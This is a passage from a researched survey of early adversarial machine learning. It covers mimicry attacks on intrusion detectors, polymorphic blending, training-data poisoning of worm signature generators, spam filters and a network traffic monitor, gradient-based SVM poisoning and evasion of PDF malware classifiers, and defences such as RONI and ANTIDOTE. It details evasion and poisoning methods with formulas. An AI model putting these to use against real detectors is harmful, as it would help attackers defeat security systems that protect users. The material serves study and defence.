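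The researchers took an attack from an existing attack program, and the detector caught it. Their first search found no way to disguise the attack, because it required three types of call that they couldn't reach through normal sequences. They then replaced part of the attack with other actions that did similar damage. After a few hours of work with the search program, they had a sequence of well over 100 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack, and it contained nothing the detector would flag as abnormal.

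Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working attack or ran it on a protected machine. They used stide to check that every part of it matched the recorded normal behaviour, but did not test whether the altered attack would still run correctly. They also studied only one attack on one server program, with one operating system and the only detector whose source code they could obtain. They regarded the result as evidence of a risk whose size they could not estimate.

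Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) provided independent evidence in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. Wagner and Soto wrote that the paper used different methods from theirs to hide attacks from this type of detector, treated the subject much more thoroughly, and had compelling experimental results. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion had already suggested that an attacker might evade stide by using only normal sequences or by making sure every minimal foreign sequence was longer than the window. A longer window makes the second method harder but doesn't hinder the first.

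Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors also examine the details of each call and whether it succeeded. A call that has no effect often fails, for example because it refers to a file that doesn't exist, so a detector that checks for failures leaves the attacker fewer calls to use as padding. Later detectors examined the details of calls.

### Matching the statistics of network traffic

Other intrusion detectors examine the contents of network packets. One of them, PAYL, learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets and reports packets with a very different distribution. This is useful against polymorphic worms, which encode themselves differently in every copy so that no fixed pattern identifies them. The encoded bytes usually have different frequencies from those in ordinary web traffic.

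In a polymorphic blending attack, the attacker also makes the byte frequencies match those of normal traffic. He encodes the attack mostly in byte values that are common in normal traffic, then adds padding to correct the remaining differences. For example, suppose 40 of the 100 bytes in an encoded attack have the same value, and this value makes up 10% of normal traffic. An exact match requires a packet of at least 400 bytes, including at least 300 bytes of padding. The attack becomes harder if normal packets are too short to hold that much padding.

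In 2006, Fogla and Lee proved that finding the best possible match in such attacks is NP-complete in general, but they found good approximate matches with standard solvers and a simpler search method. The problem's hardness therefore offers little protection in practice.

Anagram, which Wang, Parekh and Stolfo presented in the same year, models normal traffic by recording which sequences of several consecutive bytes have occurred, much as stide records sequences of system calls. Padding can make the frequencies of single bytes match those of normal traffic, but it can't remove an unfamiliar sequence from the attack itself. The attacker would also have to build the working parts of the attack from familiar sequences, which is much harder.

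Its designers also proposed dividing each packet at random and testing the parts separately. An attacker who knows what normal traffic looks like still doesn't know which bytes the detector will test together, so he can't easily balance suspicious bytes with harmless ones elsewhere in the packet. This works only while the division stays secret. As with longer windows of system calls, longer byte sequences require the detector to learn from more normal traffic before harmless packets stop causing alarms.

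## Laboratory experiments on poisoning training data

A polymorphic worm needs certain bytes to take over a victim's machine, however it encodes itself. Polygraph, the worm detector introduced earlier, learned to recognise these bytes by comparing captured copies of a worm with ordinary traffic. Its designers, Newsome, Karp and Song, soon attacked it themselves. In *Paragraph* (2006), they pointed out that the worm's author controls all the other bytes in those copies and can choose them to mislead the learner. Their attacks can work even if every captured copy has the correct label.

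### Irrelevant bytes in a worm

The red herring attack exploits the Polygraph learner whose signatures list every token (a short string of bytes) common to all captured copies of a worm. A signature matches only traffic that contains every token on its list. In the "dropped" version of the attack, the attacker starts with 400 irrelevant tokens in every copy and leaves one out once the signature is in use. The signature then misses every new copy until the learner captures one without that token and updates its list, at which point the attacker can drop another token, up to 400 times in all.

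The attacker has to find out when each new signature comes into use, although he loses little by waiting too long. A simpler version doesn't need this information. Each copy of the worm includes each of α irrelevant tokens with probability p. After the learner has captured s copies, about α · pˢ of the tokens will by chance have appeared in all of them. A new copy is blocked only if it contains all of those tokens, so the share that Polygraph misses is

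missed = 1 − p^(α · pˢ)

With 400 tokens and p = 0.995, about 242 tokens are still on the list after 100 captured copies, and Polygraph misses 70% of new copies. After 1,000 captured copies it misses about 1%, but by then the worm has had a long time to spread.

Newsome and colleagues tried this with a real attack on a web server program. The attack needs 800 bytes of filler, so they could hide 400 two-byte tokens there without making the worm longer. They trained Polygraph on captured copies and tested it on 1,000 new ones, and the results matched the formula.

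They then calculated how far a worm would spread among a million vulnerable machines if the learner watched 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. An unblocked worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining machines for each copy that reaches the learner. They assumed that Polygraph would need five copies without the attack, by which time the worm would have infected 4,990 machines. The dropped red herring attack raised this to 330,000, and the random version to 305,000 with p = 0.999. These results come from a model, but it favoured the defender in one important respect by assuming that every network received each new signature instantly.

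Hamsa, a later system, avoids much of this weakness because it stops adding tokens once a signature blocks few enough ordinary requests, which leaves out most of the irrelevant tokens. Against the random attack with p = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new worm copies after capturing 100, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues found that the dropped version of the attack could still prolong an outbreak if the attacker also got other traffic into the pool of supposed worms.

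### Tokens that occur together

Polygraph's other learner scores a request much as a naive Bayes spam filter does, by multiplying the ratios of each token's frequency in captured worms to its frequency in ordinary traffic. It sets its threshold to block at most a chosen share of ordinary traffic. Red herrings don't help against this rule, because they raise the worm's score without changing the threshold.

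The "correlated outlier" attack instead uses tokens that occur in ordinary traffic. Suppose ten tokens always appear together in one harmless kind of request, which makes up 5% of traffic. The attacker puts a random three of them in each copy of the worm. Each token then occurs in 30% of captured worms and 5% of ordinary requests, a ratio of 6. Suppose the bytes that carry out the attack occur in every worm and in 1 of 10,000 ordinary requests.

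| Request | Ratio from attack bytes | Ratio from the ten tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm with three of the tokens | 10,000 | 6³ = 216 | about 2.2 million |
| Harmless request with all ten | none | 6¹⁰ | about 60 million |

The learner scores the harmless request as far more worm-like than the worm itself, because it treats the ten tokens as independent pieces of evidence even though they always appear together in ordinary traffic. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic, and capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help. If the operator tolerates a false alarm rate of at most 1%, Polygraph will let every copy of the worm through.

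The attacker has to guess how often his tokens occur in traffic that he can't see, but Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack works even if his guess is far off. Polygraph's designers had recommended using old recordings as examples of ordinary traffic, so that nobody could slip the worm's attack bytes into them. An attacker can get round this by sending harmless traffic with his chosen tokens long before he has found a weakness to exploit.

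Newsome and colleagues thought the same attack would work on a Bayesian spam filter. For example, a spammer could include words typical of a job offer in his messages. If the recipient marked them as spam, the filter might later block a real offer.

### Making Autograph block web pages

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) relied on the fact that a spreading worm sends the same content again and again, rather than on this kind of comparison with ordinary traffic. The system flags an outside machine as a scanner if it tries and fails to connect to more than a set number of addresses. It treats everything the machine then sends over successful connections as suspicious for 24 hours, cuts that traffic into blocks, and turns the most frequent blocks into signatures. Kim and Karp deliberately chose this crude test of suspicion to show that the rest of the system worked well even with it.

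In the allergy attack, described earlier, an attacker gets a machine flagged and then uses it to repeat a legitimate request until Autograph blocks that request. Chung and Mok tested this on Autograph itself in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006), using requests for three web pages at their university. To make the attack harder, they first gave Autograph a blacklist of blocks that it must never use as signatures. The list contained every block from the three requests and from requests for five related pages.

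Autograph cuts traffic into blocks by looking for a certain pattern in the bytes, so a complete request always yields the same blocks. The attackers sent random fragments of the request instead. A fragment that starts in the middle of one block can produce a new block that runs into the next and is not on the blacklist. Chung and Mok ran ten rounds for each combination of settings. In each round, two attacking machines sent 30 different fragments 50 times each. When the fragments were at least as long as the shortest block Autograph allowed, at least eight of the ten rounds produced a signature that blocked the target.

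Many of these signatures blocked far more than the attacker intended, in some cases every request from Internet Explorer, the browser used to create the targets. The experimenters also fed Autograph only the traffic of the two attacking machines. On a real network, other scans and small worm outbreaks would have competed with the attack traffic to supply the most frequent blocks. Chung and Mok thought an attacker could overcome this with 20 machines and more repetitions, but they did not test it.

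Chung and Mok argued that checking each new signature against a recording of normal traffic would not stop an attacker who targets requests that do not exist yet. For example, news sites put the date in their web addresses, so an attacker can make the system learn next week's date today, and the check will find nothing wrong. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) reported two attacks that such checks could not stop. In an analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

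All of these systems learned which bytes were associated with worms without examining what the bytes did. Chung and Mok considered this the root of the problem. Like Newsome and colleagues, they favoured systems that monitor how an attack takes over a program. One such system, Vigilante, works out which properties of an input made the attack succeed, so it learns nothing from repeated harmless requests. These systems are harder to install because they have to run the vulnerable software.

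### How SpamBayes scores a word

Spam filters cannot watch what an email does to a machine, so they depend on the words. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, chose SpamBayes for the most detailed of the early poisoning studies. The filter first compares how common a word is in the two kinds of training mail:

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

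A word seen only in spam gets 1 and a word seen only in ham gets 0. One or two sightings are weak evidence, however, so SpamBayes pulls the score of a rare word towards a neutral value:

score(w) = (s · x + n · P(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score of a word that appears in no training message, and s sets the weight given to x. The filter then combines the scores of a message's words with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for combining separate tests. Finally, the filter compares the result with two thresholds and labels the message ham, unsure or spam.

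Consider a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. An attacker sends 100 emails that contain both "theodolite" and "thanks", and the user correctly marks them as spam. (The counts are invented.)

| Word | In ham before | In spam before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theodolite | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| thanks | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

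The two words started with nearly the same score, but the attack turned only the rare one into strong evidence of spam. A hundred new messages outweighed the two old ones containing the rare word, but barely changed the common word's count of 2,500. But any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, so the attacker has to balance how easily a word's score moves against how often the word will appear, as Huang and colleagues described.

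### Dictionary attacks

A spammer can avoid most of this trade-off by sending a whole dictionary. Nearly every email contains some uncommon words, such as a surname or a technical term, and after such an attack many of these words count as evidence of spam. Nelson and colleagues tried several word lists, including one from the spelling checker Aspell and another from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups. The Usenet list was closer to the way people write email. In the theoretical best case for the attacker, each message contained every token that could occur.

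They used the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails for testing spam filters. In one setting, the filter started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. In the other it started with 2,000, of which 75% were spam. In the larger setting, the 1% of training mail that is enough to make the filter unusable came to 101 messages, according to Nelson. Barreno and colleagues gave these figures for that level of contamination:

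| Attack, at 1% of training messages | Legitimate mail still labelled legitimate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% |
| Usenet word list | 47% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% |

With the Aspell dictionary, the filter put about a third of legitimate messages into the spam or unsure folder. Although one version of the Usenet list had only 90,000 words, the list did more damage because it contained more of the words people use in email. The last row shows a limit that no spammer could reach, since nobody can list every name and number that will appear in a message.

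The 1% figure is the attack's share of messages. The 101 attack emails, at 90,000 words each, contained about nine million words, probably more than the other 10,000 messages combined. A mail service that rejected very long messages, or trained on only part of each one, would force the attacker to send many more. The attacker could shorten each email by using only the 25,000 most common Usenet words, which Huang and colleagues expected to weaken the attack only a little.

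### Focused attacks

Sometimes an attacker wants to stop one particular email. For example, a company that expects a competitor to send an offer to a customer may be able to guess much of the offer's wording. It can send the customer spam containing those words before the offer arrives. If the customer's filter trains on that spam, it may block the offer.

Nelson and colleagues simulated this by choosing a legitimate message as the target and letting the attacker know some of its words. In one experiment, they attacked 200 targets and gave the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word. The spam scores of the guessed words generally rose, while those of the missed words could fall slightly because the attacker's messages added to the total amount of spam without containing them. Huang and colleagues considered both attacks highly effective when the attacker controlled a small percentage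 of the training mail.

Focused attacks need much shorter messages than dictionary attacks, and the attacker can add other text to hide the messages' purpose. But the simulated attacker drew his guesses from the target message, so all of them were correct. A real attacker would guess some words wrong and would not know what share he had right.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures the damage a message does before letting the filter learn from it.

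1. Take a small training set and a separate test set from mail that already has labels.
2. Train one filter on the small training set, and a second on the same set plus the new message.
3. Compare how many messages in the test set each filter labels correctly.
4. Repeat this with other random samples and average the difference.
5. If the new message makes the filter clearly worse on average, leave it out of the real training set.

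RONI uses small training sets because a single message has too little effect on a large one to measure. A 90,000-word email changes the scores of so many words in a filter trained on a small set that the damage is obvious, and RONI rejected every message from the dictionary attacks. It caught only 7% to 25% of the messages from focused attacks. Focused attacks target one future email, which is not in the test set, so most of their messages appear harmless.

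Testing every message by repeated training also made training about a hundred times slower. A person with a private filter might accept this, but it would be expensive for a large mail service. The defence needs a supply of honestly labelled mail for its tests. An attacker who knew about the defence might spread his dictionary over many shorter messages, each too weak to be rejected, but would then have to get more messages into the training set.

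In April 2008, soon after the study appeared, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that it might be worth adding RONI to the program. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something like it by intuition on the few occasions when he trained his filter by hand. A person who refuses to train on an email full of unrelated words would stop a dictionary attack, but would probably not recognise a focused one.

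### Teaching a network monitor to ignore an attack

The Berkeley group also attacked the backbone traffic detector mentioned earlier, which learns without labels. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in its traffic measurements. One such pattern might be that most links are busy by day and quiet at night. The detector removes these patterns from each new measurement and raises an alarm if what remains is large.

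A detector that treats the patterns with the most variation in its training traffic as normal works only if those patterns are in fact normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) considered an attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along a particular route. Beforehand, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The detector learns that traffic on this route varies a lot, so it is less likely to flag the later flood.

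A network with two links can illustrate how the learned pattern moves. Suppose the links carry (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30) units at three times of day. PCA fits a diagonal line to these points because the two volumes rise together. A flood that adds 20 units to the first link at the second time produces (40, 20), which is about 14 units from the line. A detector with an alarm threshold of 5 units reports it.

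Now suppose the attacker adds nothing at the quiet hour, 10 units at the middle one and 20 at the busy one during training. The training points become (10, 10), (30, 20) and (50, 30), and the detector fits a flatter line through them. The same flood at (40, 20) is now only about 4.5 units from the line and raises no alarm. The attacker in the experiments needed much less chaff than this, but would choose it in a similar way, adding more when traffic was already high.

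Rubinstein and colleagues ran the attack on recorded traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 connection points across the United States. The detector initially missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. It missed 28% after an attacker who could see only the volume on his own entry link increased traffic by 10% during training. Most floods still raised an alarm, but an attacker who could tolerate being caught could try again.

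Nelson found that the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently had little traffic left over after the detector removed the usual patterns. Floods on those flows were therefore easy to hide, even from a detector trained on clean data.

### The boiling frog attack

A large amount of chaff may raise an alarm, and the detector can then leave it out of the next training set. The attacker can avoid this by starting with very little and adding slightly more each week. Each retrained detector has learned to accept the previous week's chaff, so the small increase looks normal. This is called a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating up.

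Nelson tested increasing the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. Chaff doubles in about five weeks at 15% growth, about 14 weeks at 5% and about 70 weeks at 1%. With increases of 5% or 15%, the share of missed floods rose significantly within a few weeks. The smaller increases took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

Frequent retraining doesn't help here, because the attacker uses each corrupted model to get slightly worse data into the training set for the next. Comparing against a fixed reference, such as a week of checked traffic, might reveal the drift. However, legitimate traffic also changes over several months, and the operator would have to distinguish that change from the attack.

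### ANTIDOTE

Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, which a few extreme values can dominate just as they dominate a mean. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the five days of connections used earlier to compare the mean and the median (10, 11, 12, 13 and 14), this deviation is 1, and it stays 1 if an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000,000.

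ANTIDOTE also needed a new way of setting the alarm threshold. The usual formula gave a sensible threshold for ordinary PCA, but Nelson found that its threshold for the robust version would have flagged too much normal traffic. The replacement assumed a different distribution for the remaining variation and worked for both versions.

On clean data, the original detector and ANTIDOTE performed similarly. Nelson then compared them with 10% chaff on each of Abilene's 144 flows, one for every pair of entry and exit points. He looked at the whole range of thresholds, because an operator can always catch more floods by accepting more false alarms. Poisoning significantly worsened this trade-off for the original detector but only slightly for ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE also removed the weakness between Chicago and Los Angeles, though one flow at Washington remained moderately exposed under both detectors.

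Robust methods usually lose some accuracy when nobody is attacking, but ANTIDOTE lost little, which makes it a more attractive defence than RONI, which increases training time a hundredfold. However, ANTIDOTE protects only this one type of detector, and only while there is more legitimate data than chaff.

### Assumptions about retraining and labels

These experimenters used real learning methods, and most used real data, but they simulated the attacker. The SpamBayes results depend on the filter training on the attacker's messages in bulk, without anyone looking closely at them. The experimenters inserted the messages directly into the training set, so they did not measure how many would have arrived and stayed there. A user who trains the filter only on its mistakes would probably stop giving it dictionary emails once it recognised them as spam.

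Labelling was less of an obstacle, because these attacks work even when the user labels every message correctly. Partly for this reason, the Berkeley group considered availability attacks on a personal filter more realistic than integrity attacks. Nelson also simulated an integrity attack, with some of the attacker's messages labelled as ham.

The attacker's motive is less clear. Huang and colleagues suggested that a user who keeps losing legitimate mail will switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. But the user will also see every other spammer's advertisements, so the attacker gains only a small part of the benefit. A business trying to block a competitor's offer has a much better reason to use a focused attack, which RONI mostly fails to stop. Nelson printed several real emails that resembled dictionary or focused attacks, full of rare words and in some cases without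 any advertisement. It is impossible to tell from their content alone whether anyone meant them to poison a filter.

A larger training set is also harder to poison. A spammer can easily get 101 messages into one person's inbox. In a training set like the 500,000 Hotmail messages that Lowd and Meek used, the same 1% would be about 5,000 messages, and the attacker would need them to reach people whose judgements the provider collects.

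On the backbone network, an integrity attack was the more realistic kind, because the detector used no labels and the attacker needed nobody's cooperation. The attacker had to know which route he would later use and keep sending chaff until the detector retrained, which it did on a regular weekly schedule in the experiments. An operator could make the attack harder to plan by retraining at irregular times or on a random selection of past weeks, but some of the training data would still contain the attacker's traffic.

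## Experiments with gradient-based attacks, 2011 to 2013

Researchers had designed the earlier attacks by studying one learner closely and finding its weakness. The correlated outlier attack, for example, exploits the way Polygraph multiplies evidence and doesn't work against a detector that doesn't do this. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers, mainly at Cagliari and Tübingen, began to treat attacks as optimisation problems. They defined a quantity the attacker wants to raise or lower, such as the classifier's error or the score of a malicious file, and had a computer search for the best attack.

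Most of these searches follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's score fastest. The computer takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. This works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input, including a linear filter, a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary or a neural network. It doesn't work directly on a decision tree, whose output jumps when a feature passes a threshold.

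### Flipping labels

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, an early study in this series, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) investigated an attacker who changes some of the labels in an SVM's training data. They did not yet use gradients.

An SVM's boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it, called support vectors. Suppose a detector takes one measurement of each file, and the training data contain harmless files at 1, 2 and 3 and malicious ones at 7, 8 and 9. The boundary is at 5, halfway between 3 and 7. If an attacker relabels the file at 7 as harmless, the boundary moves to 7.5, and a new malicious file at 6 is classified as harmless. Practical SVMs tolerate some examples on the wrong side, so one false label usually does less damage. But *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies this reliance on a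 subset of the training examples as a security risk when an attacker can manipulate labels.

Choosing several labels to flip is harder. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and finding the most damaging one would require training an SVM on each. The 2011 study used a rule of thumb instead. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) then stated the problem formally as finding the flips within a given budget that cause the most errors after training. Its algorithm significantly degraded SVMs in experiments. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) extended the tests to more linear and nonlinear SVMs, but still used approximate searches to keep the computation manageable, so a better search might find more damaging flips.

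### Choosing the most harmful training example

A label has only two possible values, but an attacker can change the contents of a training example gradually. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), used this to design a training example by gradient. The attacker inserts one example, x_c, with a label he has chosen. This creates a problem on two levels:

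1. The learner trains an SVM, f, on the original data together with x_c.
2. The attacker looks for the x_c that makes the resulting f perform worst on a separate validation set.

He measures performance by the loss

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ · f(xₖ))

where xₖ is a validation example and yₖ is its true label, +1 or −1. If the true label is +1, a score of 1.5 costs nothing, a score of 0.4 costs 0.6 and a score of −1 costs 2. The attacker can't use the number of errors directly, because it stays the same until an example crosses the boundary and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow.

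This is difficult because f changes whenever x_c changes. For an image of 784 pixels, finding the best direction by trial would take 784 retrainings per step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead calculated how the trained SVM would respond to a small movement of x_c.

In the example above, suppose the attacker leaves the labels alone and inserts a file at 4, labelled harmless. The boundary moves from 5 to 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7. As long as his file is between 3 and 7, moving it by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.05, and he can work this out without retraining. If he inserts the file at 2, it isn't a support vector, and moving it slightly doesn't affect the boundary.

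The general calculation works in the same way. An SVM's score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · yᵢ · k(x, xᵢ) + b

where k measures the similarity between two inputs, αᵢ is the weight of training example i, and b is a constant. Examples well on their own side of the boundary have a weight of zero. Those on the wrong side, or too close to the boundary, have the maximum weight. Those exactly at the edge of the gap have a weight in between. When x_c moves a little, the examples at the edge must stay at the edge, and the total weights of the two classes must stay equal. These conditions form a set of linear equations, and their solution gives the change in b and in every weight. From these changes the attacker obtains the gradient of L.

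The equations hold only while no example moves from one of these groups to another. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore took many tiny steps and updated the SVM after each one. They started from a copy of a real example with its label flipped, and stopped when the loss no longer rose noticeably.

They first tried the method on points in a plane, with 25 training examples in each class, which was simple enough to compute the damage from every possible position of the inserted point. Against an SVM with a curved boundary, the search ended where the error rate was highest in the area they examined. Against a linear SVM, the damage kept growing as the point moved outwards, so they had to limit how far it could go.

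### Poisoning a digit classifier

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov then attacked linear SVMs that each distinguished two handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0) in images from MNIST, a standard collection. They used 100 images for training, 500 for validation and about 2,000 of each digit for testing. In the example runs they reported, inserting a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

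In one run, the inserted image began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and the search straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1. The optimised images did much more damage than the mislabelled images they started from, so the false label alone does not explain the result.

One image in 101 is a contamination rate of just under 1%. Kearns and Li's limit implies that no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 1% at that level of contamination, and this SVM's error rate was far higher. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov added more images, the error rate rose steadily with the share of poisoned data. The results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. They optimised the images one after another, and thought that optimising them together might be more effective.

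The simulated attacker knew all the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called this generally unrealistic, but suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. The attacker could also choose the label of the inserted image, an ability the SpamBayes attacks did not require. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged that a spammer can't control how users label his messages, and left open how he would turn the optimised features back into a real email.

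### The belief that curved boundaries were safer

Research on evasion had mostly concerned linear classifiers and others whose accepted or blocked region is convex. According to *Wild Patterns*, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade was becoming popular around 2010. With a nonlinear classifier, an attacker can't simply go down a fixed list of the best words, because a word's effect may depend on the rest of the message.

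Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, reported striking evidence for this idea. A PDF file is organised as a tree of objects, and their detector recorded which of 6,087 paths through the tree occurred in a file. It used an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two files as

k(x, xᵢ) = e^(−γ · distance²)

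Each training file mainly affects the scores of files close to it, and γ determines how quickly that influence fades with distance. In a laboratory test, the detector missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knew the model and could add anything to a file, but could not remove anything without risking damage to the attack it carried. Against a version that used a decision tree, they followed the tests that led to the verdict "malicious" and found one whose result would change if a single feature were added. They confirmed this on a real malicious file. Against a linear SVM, they added the content that the model weighted most strongly as harmless. The resulting file evaded the linear SVM but not the RBF SVM.

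For a stronger test, Šrndić and Laskov took the harmless file that the RBF SVM classified most confidently and added all its features to each of 5,000 malicious files. The number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30. (They gave the increase as 0.025%, but two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.) The same attack on a linear SVM reduced detection to about 50%. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation inside the RBF SVM was too hard for an attacker to invert. They also suggested that models that are easier to explain may be easier to evade.

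Another result in the same study should have made them more cautious. They ran the RBF detector on newly submitted files for ten weeks, and in one week it missed an entire group of 1,842 malicious files. These files all had the same structure, which placed them just on the harmless side of the boundary, and a single source had probably generated them automatically. The detector did catch a very similar group that contained 11 additional paths. The RBF SVM could therefore miss malicious files, even though copying features from one harmless file had hardly ever produced one that it missed.

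### An attack designed for nonlinear classifiers

Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described an attack that could deal with curved boundaries. Šrndić and Laskov were among the researchers. If g(x) is the classifier's score, with positive values meaning malicious, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

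Here x⁰ is the original malicious input, d measures how much the attacker has changed it, and d_max is the most he can change it. Lowd and Meek's attacker looked for the input that would get through with the least change. This attacker makes the score as low as possible using any change up to d_max, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch an input that only just gets through.

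The attacker starts at x⁰, calculates the gradient of g and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If this takes him beyond d_max, he moves back to the nearest permitted input. He repeats this until the score stops falling. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the method amounts to the largest-weights-first attack described earlier. For an RBF SVM, the gradient varies from point to point, but a short formula gives it. The attacker can therefore find the best small change at each step without inverting the nonlinear transformation.

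The search can get stuck where the score is almost flat. Suppose a classifier has one feature, a malicious training example at 0 and a harmless one at 6, and the score

g(x) = e^(−x²) − e^(−(x − 6)²) + 0.05

A malicious file starts at 1, with a score of 0.42. Following the gradient moves the file away from 0, and at 3 its score is 0.05. Moving to 3.1 lowers the score by less than 0.0002, so the search stops while the classifier still labels the file malicious. The file would have evaded the classifier if the search had continued past about 4.3.

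Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term that draws the input towards known harmless examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum covers n harmless examples, h sets how far the pull of each one reaches, and λ sets how strong it is. In the example, with a pull of e^(−(x − 6)²/10), the step from 3 to 3.1 gains about 0.025, more than a hundred times as much as before, so the search continues. They called this the mimicry term, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. The term also keeps the attack away from regions with little training data, where the attacker's estimate of the score may be wrong.

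### Results on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first used the method to make a linear SVM mistake a 3 for a 7. They let the attack change the image's grey levels by a total of 5,000, about 2.5% of the largest change possible in an image of that size. Without the mimicry term, the altered image fooled the classifier but looked only slightly like a 7, while with the term it looked like a mixture of the two digits. *Wild Patterns* later described this experiment as an attack on nonlinear classifiers, although the SVM was linear.

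The PDF experiment did include nonlinear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training, and counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. Adding material is easy because the PDF format allows a new version of a document to be appended to the old one. They set each classifier to block 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious ones it missed as the attacker added more keywords. These were the results when the attacker knew the model:

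| Classifier | Without the mimicry term | With the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Missed nearly all malicious files after 5 to 10 additions | The attack generally needed more additions |
| RBF SVM | Held out longer than the linear SVM, but the attack still worked | The attack succeeded significantly more often in some settings |
| Neural network | Resisted most attacks because the search stalled in flat regions | The attack succeeded far more often |

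The RBF SVM was therefore somewhat harder to evade than the linear one, as people had believed, but it was far from immune. The mimicry term slowed the attack on the linear SVM, which already worked well without it. For the neural network, the term often allowed a search to succeed that otherwise could not have started.

These results did not directly refute Šrndić and Laskov's experiment, because their detector had 6,087 yes-or-no features, compared with about 100 keyword counts here, and much more training data. Direct evidence came later. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov tested the gradient attack against PDFrate, an online detection service. Šrndić also developed Hidost, which generalised the features of the 2013 detector. According to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another group's genetic algorithm evaded both PDFrate and Hidost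 every time, starting from 500 malicious files. The algorithm repeatedly altered files and used the detector's score to decide which variants to keep, so it didn't need a gradient.

Attackers could also start with a harmless file instead of disguising a malicious one. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) introduced this approach, which they called "reverse mimicry", in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*. They hid malicious content inside harmless PDFs. In tests with real files, the attack easily defeated detectors that examined only a file's structure.

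### Surrogate classifiers

An attacker who can't see the model can't calculate its gradient. Biggio and colleagues therefore tested how well a surrogate classifier could replace the model. Their attacker collects files, submits them to the real detector, trains a surrogate on the labels it returns, and follows the surrogate's gradient.

The surrogates in the PDF experiment were trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the real classifiers. Without the mimicry term, attacks designed against them succeeded almost as often as attacks by someone who knew the real model. Training them on the files' true labels instead of the detector's gave similar results, because the detector labelled almost all the files correctly. An attacker with a reliably labelled collection of files might therefore not need to query the detector.

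Attacks carry over from the surrogate to the real classifier largely because both were trained on the same kind of data. If a keyword is common in harmless files and rare in malicious ones, both will probably treat it as a sign of harmlessness, even if they give it different weights. Minimising the score also takes the file well past the surrogate's boundary, so it can still get through if the real boundary is slightly different. *Wild Patterns* notes that such high-confidence attacks transfer better than ones that make the smallest possible change.

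The test favoured the attacker, who knew the features and the type of classifier and had 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training data. A real attacker might have older files or files from another source. However, the surrogate need not be the same type of classifier as the target. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recommends choosing a surrogate with a smoother score, which is easier to optimise against, and then testing the results on the real system.

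### Failed attacks as evidence of security

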